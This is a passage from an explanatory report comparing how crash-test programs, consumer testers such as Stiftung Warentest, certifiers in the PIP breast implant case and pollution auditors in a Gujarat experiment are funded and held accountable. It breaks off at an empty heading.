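However, advance notice also lets carmakers have cars rated before the rules tighten. Euro NCAP assessed 17 cars in 2023, 41 in 2024 and 108 in 2025, the last year of the old protocol. Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025* attributes the increase partly to the tighter rules coming in 2026. Ratings stay valid for about six years, so some of these cars will still carry star ratings from the easier test into the 2030s.

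Euro NCAP ratings also cluster at the top. Of the 166 cars assessed under the 2023 rules, 71% earned five stars and 25% earned four. The combined 96% is almost the same as the American figure that Kulisch criticized. Carmakers design for whatever the rules reward, so frequent tightening doesn't keep the scores spread out for long, but it does raise what a car must do to earn its stars. Thierry Koskas of Citroën told Autocar that the previous C3, once a four-star car, would now get none (*Euro NCAP standards threatening small, affordable cars*).

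Koskas meant this as a complaint. He argued that the old C3 had not become unsafe and that meeting the new requirements was costly. He also doubted the value of some required systems, since many drivers switch them off. Euro NCAP denies that safety equipment is what makes new cars expensive, but its technical director accepts that some companies would rather save the money. The director named Dacia as a brand that "clearly doesn't aim for five stars," according to Smy, in *Safety tech not making new cars too expensive, says Euro NCAP*.

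### When each program introduced its tests

The table gives the year each program first rated cars on a comparable test. Dates for the US government program are model years, which usually begin the previous fall.

| Test | US NCAP | Euro NCAP | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width frontal crash | 1979 | 2015 | None |
| Moderate overlap frontal crash | None | 1997 | 1995 |
| Small overlap frontal crash | None | None | 2012 |
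| Side crash with a moving barrier | 1997 | 1997 | 2003 |
| Side crash into a pole | 2011 | About 1999, optional at first | None |
| Rollover resistance | 2001 | None | None |
| Injury to a pedestrian the car hits | 2027 | 1997 | None |
| Automatic braking for other cars | 2018 | 2014 | 2013 |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | 2027, with credit for some 2026 models | 2016 | 2019 |

The American program started 18 years before Euro NCAP and is still the only one of the three that rates rollover resistance. Some of the gaps between the programs also reflect different crash patterns. In 2003, pedestrians accounted for 13% of traffic deaths in the United States and about 20% in Europe, while rollovers killed more than 10,000 people in the United States. European officials told GAO that rollovers were not a major problem with their smaller cars. But about 5,000 pedestrians died in the United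 States that year, so different priorities can hardly justify a wait of nearly 30 years on pedestrian safety.

### Funding or legal form

Taxpayers also fund part of Euro NCAP, so public money can't be the main reason for the slower American pace. The programs differ in how governments take part. Britain's transport department has a seat on Euro NCAP's board, which meets three times a year and approves new protocols, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport*. When GAO studied Euro NCAP, governments could vote on changes but none could veto them. Carmakers could join the technical discussions, but the committees could ignore their views.

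Officials from Euro NCAP and the Australian program told GAO that they could move faster because they did not have to follow government procedures. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the example of IIHS supports their account. IIHS, which gets its money from a completely different source, can decide on a new test internally at any time and has also moved quickly.

Japan's program is also a government one. Compulsory insurance, which every car owner buys, funds it, and a committee appointed by the transport ministry runs it. The program kept adding tests even though the committee includes carmakers' representatives and decides by consensus. It started with one frontal test in 1995, added a side test in 1999 and a second frontal test in 2000, and was also rating pedestrian protection by the time of GAO's study. The ministry could overrule the committee but had never done so.

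Legal form therefore seems to explain more than funding does, although four or five programs are too few to prove it. It is not quite the whole explanation, since NHTSA chose to revise its standards before its ratings. NHTSA's slower procedure also has some value, because the agency must explain its decisions and answer objections in public. It has kept inspectors' judgment out of its scores because it wants results that others can reproduce. Euro NCAP lowers a score when its inspectors see a danger that the dummy's readings missed, a practice that several carmakers told GAO was subjective.

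Funding mainly affects how much a program can test. Carmakers' fees help Euro NCAP rate far more cars than its members are obliged to pay for. Carmakers called the first tests impossible, but they now pay for testing because buyers expect to see star ratings and because a member can have a car tested even if its maker doesn't pay.

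## Consumer Reports and Stiftung Warentest: testing paid for by readers and the state

Consumer Reports and Stiftung Warentest get most of their income from readers who pay for test results. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit founded in 1936, rates products from cars to kitchen appliances. Stiftung Warentest, a foundation that the West German state created in 1964, publishes the magazines *test* and *Finanztest*. Both buy products anonymously, as IIHS buys its cars, and neither carries advertising. But Stiftung Warentest also earns some money from companies whose products it grades.

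### Income by source

The figures below come from Consumer Reports' *Financials* and Stiftung Warentest's *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023), its annual report.

| Source of income | Consumer Reports, year to May 2025 | Stiftung Warentest, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions, magazines, books and other sales | $208.3m (75%) | €50.2m (78%) |
| Donations and grants | $36.1m (13%) | None listed |
| Investments | $32.0m (12%) | €6.9m (11%) |
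| Licenses to advertise with the tester's logo | Not listed separately | €5.7m (9%) |
| Federal grant | Not listed separately | €0.5m (1%) |
| Other | Not listed separately | €1.1m (2%) |

Companies pay for licenses to use the foundation's logo in advertisements. Until 2013 they didn't need a contract, and some advertised outdated results or products that the foundation had never tested. A license now costs between €11,300 for one year and €65,200 for three years including television and cinema. Few companies would pay to advertise a bad grade, so the foundation earns more when more products do well.

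This incentive is probably too weak to matter much. The foundation signed 545 licenses in 2023, and the most expensive type brings in about 0.1% of one year's income. A separate nonprofit company, RAL, handles the contracts. The foundation also retests some licensed products to see whether the manufacturer has changed them. It retested 72 in 2023 and found no significant changes, but one product lost its license in 2022.

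### What readers' money buys

Consumer Reports spends more than $30 million a year buying products and testing them in its own laboratories, according to What's New in Publishing's *Consumer Reports’ Membership Model Shields Revenue as Traffic Declines*. It also spent $56 million on promotion and marketing in the year to May 2025. A tester with a few large funders could avoid most of the marketing expense, but Consumer Reports has roughly 4.6 million members, so no single member can threaten it by leaving.

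Readers have little use for a test that everything passes. In 2023 Stiftung Warentest recommended only 24 of 110 breakfast cereals and gave good grades to three of ten rotary battery lawn mowers. It also made the top rating for actively managed investment funds much harder to earn. These examples come from its own annual report and are not averages, but they are very different from the American government's crash ratings.

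Readers also influence what gets tested. Stiftung Warentest added washer-dryers to its 2023 washing machine tests because readers kept asking for them, even though few people own one. Dangers to people other than the buyer may therefore get less attention. Since 2004, the foundation has tried to correct for this by checking how the manufacturers of some products treat their workers and the environment.

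Readers have not paid for all of the work on new tests. A European Union research program supported work by the foundation and ten other organizations on how to test whether appliances wear out too early. The foundation now uses the resulting method to test washing machines. It also shares the cost of testing phones, cameras and televisions with consumer groups in other countries, so it can test more models.

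### The Suzuki Samurai lawsuit

In 1988 Consumer Reports rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, "not acceptable" because it might roll over when a driver swerved. The Samurai had stayed upright in its first runs on the magazine's established course, but it tipped onto two wheels after the staff continued testing and altered the course. They said the new course better represented an emergency, and that a colleague had rolled the Samurai at low speed before the formal tests. NHTSA declined to open a defect investigation that year, finding that the Samurai's rollover record was similar to those of comparable vehicles.

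Suzuki sued in 1996, after the magazine mentioned the test again in an anniversary issue. Under American law it had to show that the publisher, then called Consumers Union, knew its statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. A federal judge dismissed the case, but in 2002 an appeals court ruled that a jury could reasonably find that the staff had rigged the test. Suzuki also argued that Consumers Union had a financial motive, because it needed money for a new headquarters. Relying on readers for money does create an incentive to exaggerate dangers, since alarming results sell more magazines.

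The two sides settled in 2004, before a jury heard the evidence. Consumers Union paid nothing and did not retract the rating, but acknowledged that readers could have misunderstood its statement that the Samurai "easily" rolled over. But it had spent eight years defending the case, and in American courts each side usually pays its own lawyers. In the year to May 2025, Consumer Reports' operating revenue exceeded its costs by only $212,000. A long lawsuit could have turned that surplus into a loss, though its investments would have covered the bill. A small tester without savings might have had to withdraw a sound rating.

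### Wrong without a conflict of interest

In January 2007 Consumer Reports reported that most of the 12 infant car seats it had tested had failed in crashes at ordinary speeds. It withdrew the report two weeks later. An outside laboratory had run the side-impact tests, which were meant to simulate a crash at 38 miles an hour. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that they simulated one at more than 70. When the agency tested the seats under the intended conditions, they stayed in their bases.

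Confusing the speed of a striking car with the speed it gives the car it hits can produce an error of about this size. When a moving car hits a stationary car of the same weight and the two move off together, the second car reaches half the first car's original speed. A test rig that accelerates a child seat to the full 38 miles an hour therefore simulates a crash in which the striking car was travelling at 76.

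Consumer Reports' independence from manufacturers could not prevent a technical mistake. NHTSA checked the result with its own test, and it helped that the agency had its own engineers and equipment. But an unfairly bad rating is more likely to be checked than an unfairly good one, because the manufacturer has a reason to challenge it. A manufacturer that gets an undeserved good rating will keep quiet, which leaves only its competitors to complain. One German company, bett1, sued Stiftung Warentest, arguing that the foundation had declared a rival's mattress the winner without fully testing it. A Berlin court dismissed the claim in 2021, and bett1 appealed.

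### Manufacturers in the German courts

German courts have generally given Stiftung Warentest considerable freedom. The main precedent is a 1975 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice on a ski-binding manufacturer's suit over a report published in 1969. Courts have since required a tester to be neutral and competent and to try to get the facts right. Its methods and conclusions must be defensible, but they need not be the only reasonable ones. BDI, the federation of German industry, noted in a guide to the case law that no final judgment had ever ordered the foundation to pay damages.

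The courts are stricter about plain errors of fact. In 2014 a Munich court barred the foundation from stating, in a list of dubious investments, that prosecutors were investigating the people behind one company. LHR, the law firm that won the injunction, says the statement was untrue.

Recent court cases over the foundation's laboratory tests have had mixed results. In 2023 the seller of Maxi-Cosi child seats tried to stop the foundation from publishing a failing grade. The foundation had found naphthalene, a suspected carcinogen, in a warning label on the seats. A Munich court rejected the request without a hearing, and an appeal failed. In another case, a manufacturer alleged that the foundation had ignored the care instructions for a merino duvet that shrank in cleaning. A court-appointed expert could not settle the matter, and more than four years after the test the parties still disagreed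 about whether to repeat the washing.

The foundation did much worse against Pyrexx, a smoke detector manufacturer. It gave Pyrexx's detector a failing grade in its January 2021 issue, and Pyrexx at first failed to get an injunction. But the court's expert and other experts the foundation consulted later concluded that the test conditions had disadvantaged the detector, and the foundation withdrew the grade in February 2024. In 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt held the foundation liable in principle for the consequences of the flawed test, as reported in Euro Security's *When tests become a matter of market power* (2026).

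MTR Legal's *Frankfurt Higher Regional Court*, a law firm's summary of what appears to be the same ruling, says that the test procedure must be comprehensible, appropriate and free of errors. If later courts apply this literally, testers will find it much harder to meet than a requirement to have a defensible method. The risk of paying damages should make testers more careful about their methods, but it may also make them more reluctant to give failing grades. Manufacturers can sue over grades that are too low, while buyers misled by a generous grade will seldom lose enough to justify a lawsuit.

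### Free riders

A test costs the same however many people read it, and anyone who has read the results can share them for free, so people have a reason to let others pay. Stiftung Warentest carried out 348 investigations in 2023. If each had to recover an equal share of the foundation's total costs, it would have needed to bring in about €175,000. At the current website price of €4.90 for a single test, that would take roughly 36,000 buyers.

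Far more people use Stiftung Warentest's results than pay for them. In a 2023 survey for the foundation, 96% of Germans knew of it and 74% had great or very great trust in its work. Yet its magazines and website averaged about 577,000 paying subscribers, equal to less than 1% of the population. The foundation helps journalists spread its findings, and it counted about 19,000 online articles in 2023. A parent who hears on the radio about a dangerous child seat benefits without subscribing. Sales therefore understate the tests' value, which is the best argument for public money.

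Other businesses can also profit from the tests without paying for them. *Stiftung Warentest gewinnt gegen chip.de* by Pfitzer (2026), a German lawyer, describes the foundation's suit against chip.de, a consumer website with more than 20 million monthly users. One chip.de article listed the foundation's winning washing machines beside more than 40 links to shops. Another published for free detailed showerhead grades that the foundation charged for. Chip.de earned a commission when readers bought through such links.

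In September 2026 a regional court in Frankfurt ruled for the foundation on every point. It found that chip.de had exploited the reputation of the foundation's trademark. It also treated each product test as a legally protected database, with the winners and grades as its most valuable part. The court reasoned that giving these away deprived the foundation of the income that paid for the testing.

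AI tools may be harder to deal with. Consumer Reports' web visits fell by double digits over 18 months, at times by nearly 30%, as people increasingly found product advice elsewhere, including from AI, according to What's New in Publishing. Stiftung Warentest got 69.5% of its web visits from search engines in 2023, so it could easily lose visits in the same way. The trademark part of the Frankfurt ruling depended heavily on the shopping links and might not apply to a chatbot that simply names the best washing machine, though the database part might.

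### Fewer readers, the same testing costs

Subscriptions to the magazine *test* fell by 6.1% in 2023, to about 290,000, and newsstand sales fell by nearly 10%. Revenue from the magazine still rose by 1.2%, and revenue from the website rose by 15%. New online subscribers did not fully replace the print readers who left, so total subscriptions fell by 2.4%. The foundation spent 8% less that year on outside testing and other direct costs of its investigations, while its staff costs rose by 8%.

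According to its *Financial Statements 2023*, Consumer Reports had sales of $223.3 million in the year to May 2022. Three years later, sales were $208.3 million, 7% lower before adjusting for inflation. It lost $17.5 million on its operations in the year to May 2024 and cut costs by $20 million the following year. Spending on developing content rose slightly, while the budget for advocacy and education fell by a quarter. Consumer Reports has protected the work that readers pay for and cut work that benefits people who don't subscribe.

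### From annual grants to an endowment

An endowment is capital that an organization invests and keeps, spending only the returns. Stiftung Warentest's endowment was €75 million at the start of 2012, according to its statutes (Stiftung Warentest, 2016), which require the foundation to preserve it in full. The statutes also provided for a yearly federal grant. The endowment had reached €180 million by the end of 2022, and the foundation received its last grant in 2023.

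A government can reduce an annual grant after a test that embarrasses it or an important industry. Even without a threat, a tester that expects to ask for money next year may hold back. Austria's consumer tester, VKI, received an average of €3.8 million a year under a contract covering 2023 to 2025, according to the Austrian Parliament. This gave VKI three years of security, after which it needed a new agreement. Donations can stop too, a risk the AI evaluator METR must consider. A funder that has already paid for an endowment can no longer punish the tester by cutting its budget.

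Investment returns also don't fall when readers cancel their subscriptions, and they can pay for a test whose results few people would buy. Stiftung Warentest already needs this money. In 2023 its costs exceeded its other income by €3.1 million, and €6.9 million from its investments turned the loss into a surplus. Consumer Reports has about $364 million in investments, which gave it a similar cushion when its operations lost money in 2024.

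However, an endowment has to be very large to replace all income from readers. The foundation's investment income covered only 11% of its 2023 costs. To cover them all at the same rate of return, it would need about €1.6 billion instead of €180 million, and more to keep up with inflation. A tester funded this way could also lose touch with the public, because it would still get paid if nobody read its work.

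Even with an endowment, the federal government still appoints all seven members of the foundation's supervisory board, who choose its chief executive. In 2023 the board included the heads of two federal agencies. The government also appoints an 18-member advisory council, which can object to individual tests and is split equally among consumer representatives, industry representatives and neutral experts. A government that wanted a more lenient tester could try to get one through these appointments, although the four-year terms would slow it down.

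## PIP breast implants: a certifier paid by the manufacturer

In March 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a manufacturer in the south of France, was filling breast implants with a silicone gel that no authority had approved. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, the certifier that grew out of the Rhineland boiler association, to audit it. Le Quotidien du médecin, a medical newspaper, counted 13 TÜV inspections between October 1997 and January 2010, none of which found a breach of the rules. After PIP went bankrupt, thousands of women sued the certifier instead.

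### Notified bodies

A medical device needs a CE mark to be sold in the European Union. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer must first get a certificate from a notified body, an organization that a member state has designated to assess products. Many notified bodies are private companies. The manufacturer chooses one, signs a contract with it and pays its fees. The notified body can be in another country, as PIP's was, and its certificate is valid throughout the European market.

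The manufacturer therefore chooses its certifier from the bodies the state has approved. Notified bodies have competitors, unlike UL in its monopoly years, so a manufacturer that finds one too strict can apply to another. Patients have no say in the choice and seldom know which body issued the certificate.

Under the 1993 directive that applied to PIP, a manufacturer could qualify mainly through an audit of its quality system, the written procedures by which it designs, makes and inspects its products. Auditors check that the procedures are adequate and that staff follow them. *PIP breast implants* (TÜV Rheinland, 2023) states that TÜV Rheinland never tested PIP's implants, because the law did not require it to.

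### How PIP hid the gel

TÜV Rheinland first approved PIP's quality system in October 1997. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, PIP also had to submit the design of its silicone implants. It did so on February 25, 2004, and received a certificate 19 days later. The design file named a gel from the American supplier NuSil. But PIP had been using a different gel since October 2002, according to the criminal investigation summarized in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation. AFP's *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) describes the substitute as cheaper, industrial-grade silicone.

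TÜV Rheinland told PIP when its auditors were coming, and PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel before they arrived. PIP also deleted its purchases of that gel from its computerized records, but it did not falsify its records of approved NuSil gel purchases, which showed a sharp fall from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought no NuSil gel but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it.

The auditors had a chance to notice when they examined the purchasing department during audits between November 2004 and February 2009. Some of them told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit.

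France's health products agency finally found the substitute gel when it inspected PIP on March 16 and 17, 2010. Two weeks later the company was in liquidation, having sold nearly a million implants since 2001. DW's *European court rules women have little chance of compensation* (2017) reports that about 300,000 women in 65 countries were affected, while Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) gives 400,000. About 30,000 of the women were in France, where more than 18,000 had had their implants removed by October 2018.

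The French health ministry recommended removing the implants as a precaution because they could rupture early and their gel could cause inflammation. AFP reported that officials in several countries said the implants were not toxic and that they did not expect an increased risk of breast cancer.

A French criminal court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeal court upheld his conviction in 2016, and a final ruling in 2018 recognized TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud, according to Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* (2018).

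### Whether a certifier owes anything to patients

Because the patients had no contract with TÜV Rheinland, they generally had to show that the certifier's duties existed partly to protect them and that it had neglected those duties to win compensation. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000, arguing that TÜV Rheinland could have discovered the fraud by looking at delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the directive required.

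In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to visit unannounced, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply with the directive, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfill its obligations. The court also found that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who use the devices, but left national law to decide when a negligent notified body must compensate them. Two British barristers, Palmer and Campbell (2017), observed in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that this sent the question of liability firmly back to the national courts.

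German courts have ruled for the certifier every time. The Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, and the last German case ended in 2023. TÜV Rheinland counts more than 240 German decisions in its favor and says that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain have also dismissed claims.

French courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon ruled in 2013 that it was, whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court overturned the ruling in 2015, so women who had received provisional payments technically owed the money back. In January 2017 the Toulon court found for the plaintiffs in a second case and awarded €3,000 each to 20,000 of them. In October 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 appeal ruling and sent that case to Paris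 for a new hearing.

In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence became the first in France to hold TÜV Rheinland liable. According to the court's summary (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021), the obvious mismatch between gel purchases and implants called for further investigation, especially unannounced visits. Such visits would have exposed the fraud, because PIP hid the gel only when it expected auditors.

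The Cour de cassation upheld this part of the ruling in May 2023. It applied the European court's test and treated the missing purchases as the evidence that should have prompted TÜV Rheinland to act. The auditors could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered. But the Cour de cassation canceled the damages because the Aix court had contradicted itself. It had blamed TÜV Rheinland for implants sold since April 2001, although PIP switched gels in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the missing purchases in November 2004. On that reasoning, a woman who received her implants in 2003 would have difficulty blaming TÜV Rheinland for what its auditors missed in 2004.

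The Cour de cassation sent the question of damages to an appeal court in Lyon. In a companion case, it rejected a ruling that the certifier had no duty to make surprise visits before September 2006. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, cite two further rulings, from January and June 2024, for the principle that a certifier can be liable if it should have made inspections that could have revealed the defect.

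Some women have won much more than €3,000. A group of 13 won an average of €16,555 each from the Aix court, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). In January 2024 a court awarded more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, most of them British, or about the same amount per woman. TÜV Rheinland's lawyer recommended an appeal.

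### The payment conflict or the mandate

TÜV Rheinland says that PIP gave its auditors complete but false documentation and concealed every sign of the unapproved gel. The criminal courts agreed that PIP had defrauded TÜV. But TÜV may also have been careless, because hiding the purchases of unapproved gel did not explain the missing purchases of approved gel.

In the French proceedings, TÜV Rheinland replied that the gap looks obvious only in hindsight. It said that to find the gap, an auditor would have had to pick out one NuSil product among many raw materials, calculate how much gel each year's implants required, and allow for existing stocks and canceled orders. It also argued that PIP's implants had shown no sign of a problem, because their cumulative rupture rate was about 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, in line with other manufacturers' implants, and rose only at the end of 2009.

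The rupture figures are a fair defense against the charge that TÜV Rheinland ignored complaints, but the argument about bookkeeping is less persuasive. Matching every delivery to every implant would have been a lot of work, but TÜV Rheinland could easily have noticed that PIP went a whole year without ordering the main ingredient. Old stock might have explained the gap, and TÜV Rheinland could have checked that with one question to NuSil.

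None of these judgments found that TÜV Rheinland knew about the substitute gel and kept quiet to protect its fees. It would also have had little reason to, since PIP had about 120 employees and can't have been an important client for a certifier of TÜV Rheinland's size.

The limits of the certifier's mandate explain more of the failure than who paid it. The directive allowed notified bodies to visit unannounced and run tests while there, but it did not generally require either. A surprise visit would probably have caught PIP, whoever paid for it. Manufacturers' fees can fund such visits, as they do for UL's factory inspections. A publicly funded tester that always announced its visits would have been as easy to fool. The French health agency, which took no certification fees from PIP, also needed more than seven years to find the fraud, though auditing PIP's quality system was not its job.

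Payment may still have mattered, because it affects how a certifier uses its discretion. An optional surprise visit takes up the notified body's time and may annoy a client who can switch to a competitor that always announces its visits. Such visits can become rare without anyone being dishonest. With one manufacturer and one certifier, the case can't show how much of TÜV Rheinland's caution came from these incentives and how much from its reading of the law. It does suggest that a certifier whose client can leave should not decide whether surprise visits are necessary.

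Liability to patients could counteract this pressure, but in the PIP case it has been slow and uneven. TÜV Rheinland owed nothing in Germany, while a French court put damages for the same audits at more than €16,000 per woman. In France, the dispute over damages was still going on almost 20 years after the November 2004 audit. A certifier deciding how carefully to check a client's invoices could hardly have predicted what it would owe.

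### Stricter audits after 2017

The EU began tightening its supervision of notified bodies in 2013 and replaced the old directive with the Medical Device Regulation in 2017. The regulation requires a notified body to audit a manufacturer's quality system at least once a year and to visit unannounced at least once every five years. During the unannounced visit, it must test a sample of the devices or otherwise confirm that production matches the approved design. For the riskiest devices, auditors must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials bought or produced match the number of finished devices, a check that would have revealed the missing gel at PIP.

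PIP's fraud lasted almost seven and a half years, so at least one surprise visit would have occurred during it. But the first visit could have come nearly five years after the fraud began, when PIP may already have sold several hundred thousand implants.

Experts from the European Commission and other member states now also help the national authority assess each applicant to become a notified body, which makes it harder for one country to approve a weak certifier that can then serve all of Europe. A lead auditor generally can't audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. A manufacturer must disclose whether another notified body has refused its application, which makes it riskier to shop around for a lenient one. But the manufacturer still chooses the notified body and pays its fees. Prescrire, a French medical journal, expected the stronger powers to take several years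 to have an effect.

The tougher rules soon produced a backlog. Notified bodies had to qualify again, and manufacturers needed new certificates even for devices that had been on sale for years. According to the French regulator, ANSM, France had only one notified body for devices under the new regulation until it designated a second in April 2024. Across the EU, manufacturers had filed about 8,100 applications and received about 2,000 certificates by October 2022, according to the European Commission. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, which let many products stay on the market with certificates issued under the old rules.

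A shortage of certifiers also changes the conflict of interest created when manufacturers pay them. A notified body with a long waiting list can replace a lost client, which should make it easier to be strict. But it also has less time for each manufacturer, and refusing certification may leave patients without a device that has no substitute.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation by replacing the fixed five-year life of certificates with periodic reviews and allowing more remote audits. This should free auditors for new applications, and many low-risk manufacturers probably don't need a visit every year. But PIP hid its gel from auditors who were inside the factory, and it would be even easier for a manufacturer to hide something from auditors on a video call.

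## Pollution audits in Gujarat: an experiment in changing who pays and chooses

The PIP case involved one manufacturer and one certifier, so it could not show how much it mattered that PIP chose TÜV Rheinland. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, four economists ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They let about half of the factories keep hiring and paying their own pollution auditors. The rest got auditors they neither chose nor paid.

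### Audits sold for less than they cost

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The firm's team visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

The court had tried to prevent abuse. Audit teams needed members with degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and shopped for low prices. Auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants in the control group paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while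 a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At these prices, some auditors cannot have taken all the samples.

The board didn't trust the reports and gave them only a cursory review. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report to one of the study's funders, adds that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because, they said, they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

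### The reformed audits

The experiment covered plants, mostly textile makers, around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the treatment group and 240 to the control group. In 2009 and 2010 they also randomly assigned an auditor to each treatment plant. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough for a proper audit and a modest profit.

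Staff from engineering colleges then rechecked 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the first year an auditor's accuracy did not affect the fee. In the second year the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

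Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some control plants. The auditors there did not know this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could therefore compare auditors' reports with a second measurement under both systems.

The money in the central pool was raised for the study, so the treatment plants paid nothing for their audits. This separated the payer from the tested party more completely than a permanent system probably could.

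### Readings just below the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting came from particulates, the fine solids in chimney smoke. In the control group, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but 59% exceeded it in the back-checks. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

A reading in that range shows that the plant complies without looking suspiciously good, and it is easy to make up. The back-checks found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, so some auditors had apparently not measured pollution even when an accurate reading would have pleased their client.

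The table compares the two groups near the end of the second year. In the last three rows, a smaller gap means more truthful reporting.

| Measure | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: extra readings just below the limit in audits, compared with back-checks | 27.0 points | 8.5 points |
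| All pollutants: extra readings within the limit in audits, compared with back-checks | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| All pollutants: average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The fourth row shows the study's main result. In the control group, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The reforms cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Treatment auditors still reported far more particulate readings just below the limit than the back-checks found, so some of them were still lying, or at least guessing.

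Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports in the two groups and found that these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at treatment plants than at control plants. So the reforms led firms that were already able to report high pollution to do so, rather than merely attracting more honest or more skilled firms.

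### Emissions and costs

About six months after the last audits, the researchers arranged a survey of pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. J-PAL, the research center with which the economists are affiliated, puts the reduction at 28% in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

That estimate is much less certain than the one for false reporting. A few extremely dirty control plants are partly responsible for it, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

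The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, probably because of how the board punished violations. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70% of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time, so a plant slightly over the limit faced little risk of these penalties even if its auditor reported honestly.

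A parallel experiment spent money on government inspectors instead. Recently retired board staff helped raise inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year at 481 plants, according to Duflo and colleagues' report to the funder. The board cited these plants more than twice as often as the 480 others, but the preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. A later summary of the research grant on Grantome reports a modest improvement in compliance at a high cost, because the board had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. The extra visits went to randomly chosen plants, and the board may already have known about most of the worst polluters.

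The reformed audits were cheap. Proper sampling added about $400 per plant per year and the back-checks about $180. Duflo and colleagues put the total cost at around $1,300 per plant, including some pollution-control equipment, and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300. The benefit figure is little more than a guess, since they valued each pollutant at the rates China and Colombia charge factories for emitting it. They acknowledged in their report to the funder that they could not rule out a net benefit of zero.

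### Four reforms at once

Every plant in the treatment group got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee or the back-checks. The sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some of the parts would work alone. Without back-checks, an auditor can take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If the plant still chooses the auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable despite the back-checks. A randomly assigned auditor will still skip the sampling if the fee doesn't cover it.

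The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it began a year after the rest. Reported pollution in the treatment group had been falling from season to season, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to that trend when the bonus started. The control group showed no similar jump. The bonus is the obvious explanation, though something else could have changed at the same time.

If so, auditors were still understating pollution at the end of the first year, even though someone other than the plant assigned and paid them and they knew about the back-checks. Taking the choice of auditor away from the plant would therefore not have been enough. Some of the earlier fall in reported pollution may also have occurred because auditors gradually became lenient again after seeing that inaccurate reports had no consequences for them.

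There is weaker evidence that the back-checks had an effect of their own. In the last season, auditors who had recently been back-checked at a control plant, where they had never expected it, reported more accurately at other control plants.

The development blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the experiment compared the reforms with a straw man. The blogger found it unsurprising that independent auditors did better than ones the factories chose and paid, and pointed out that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. The objection is partly fair, because the experiment did not compare the package with a cheaper reform, such as back-checks on auditors whom the plants still chose. But arrangements like the control group's are common around the world, so it was useful to measure how badly one performed. The same blogger credited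 the study with helping to overcome resistance inside the board.

### What the state kept

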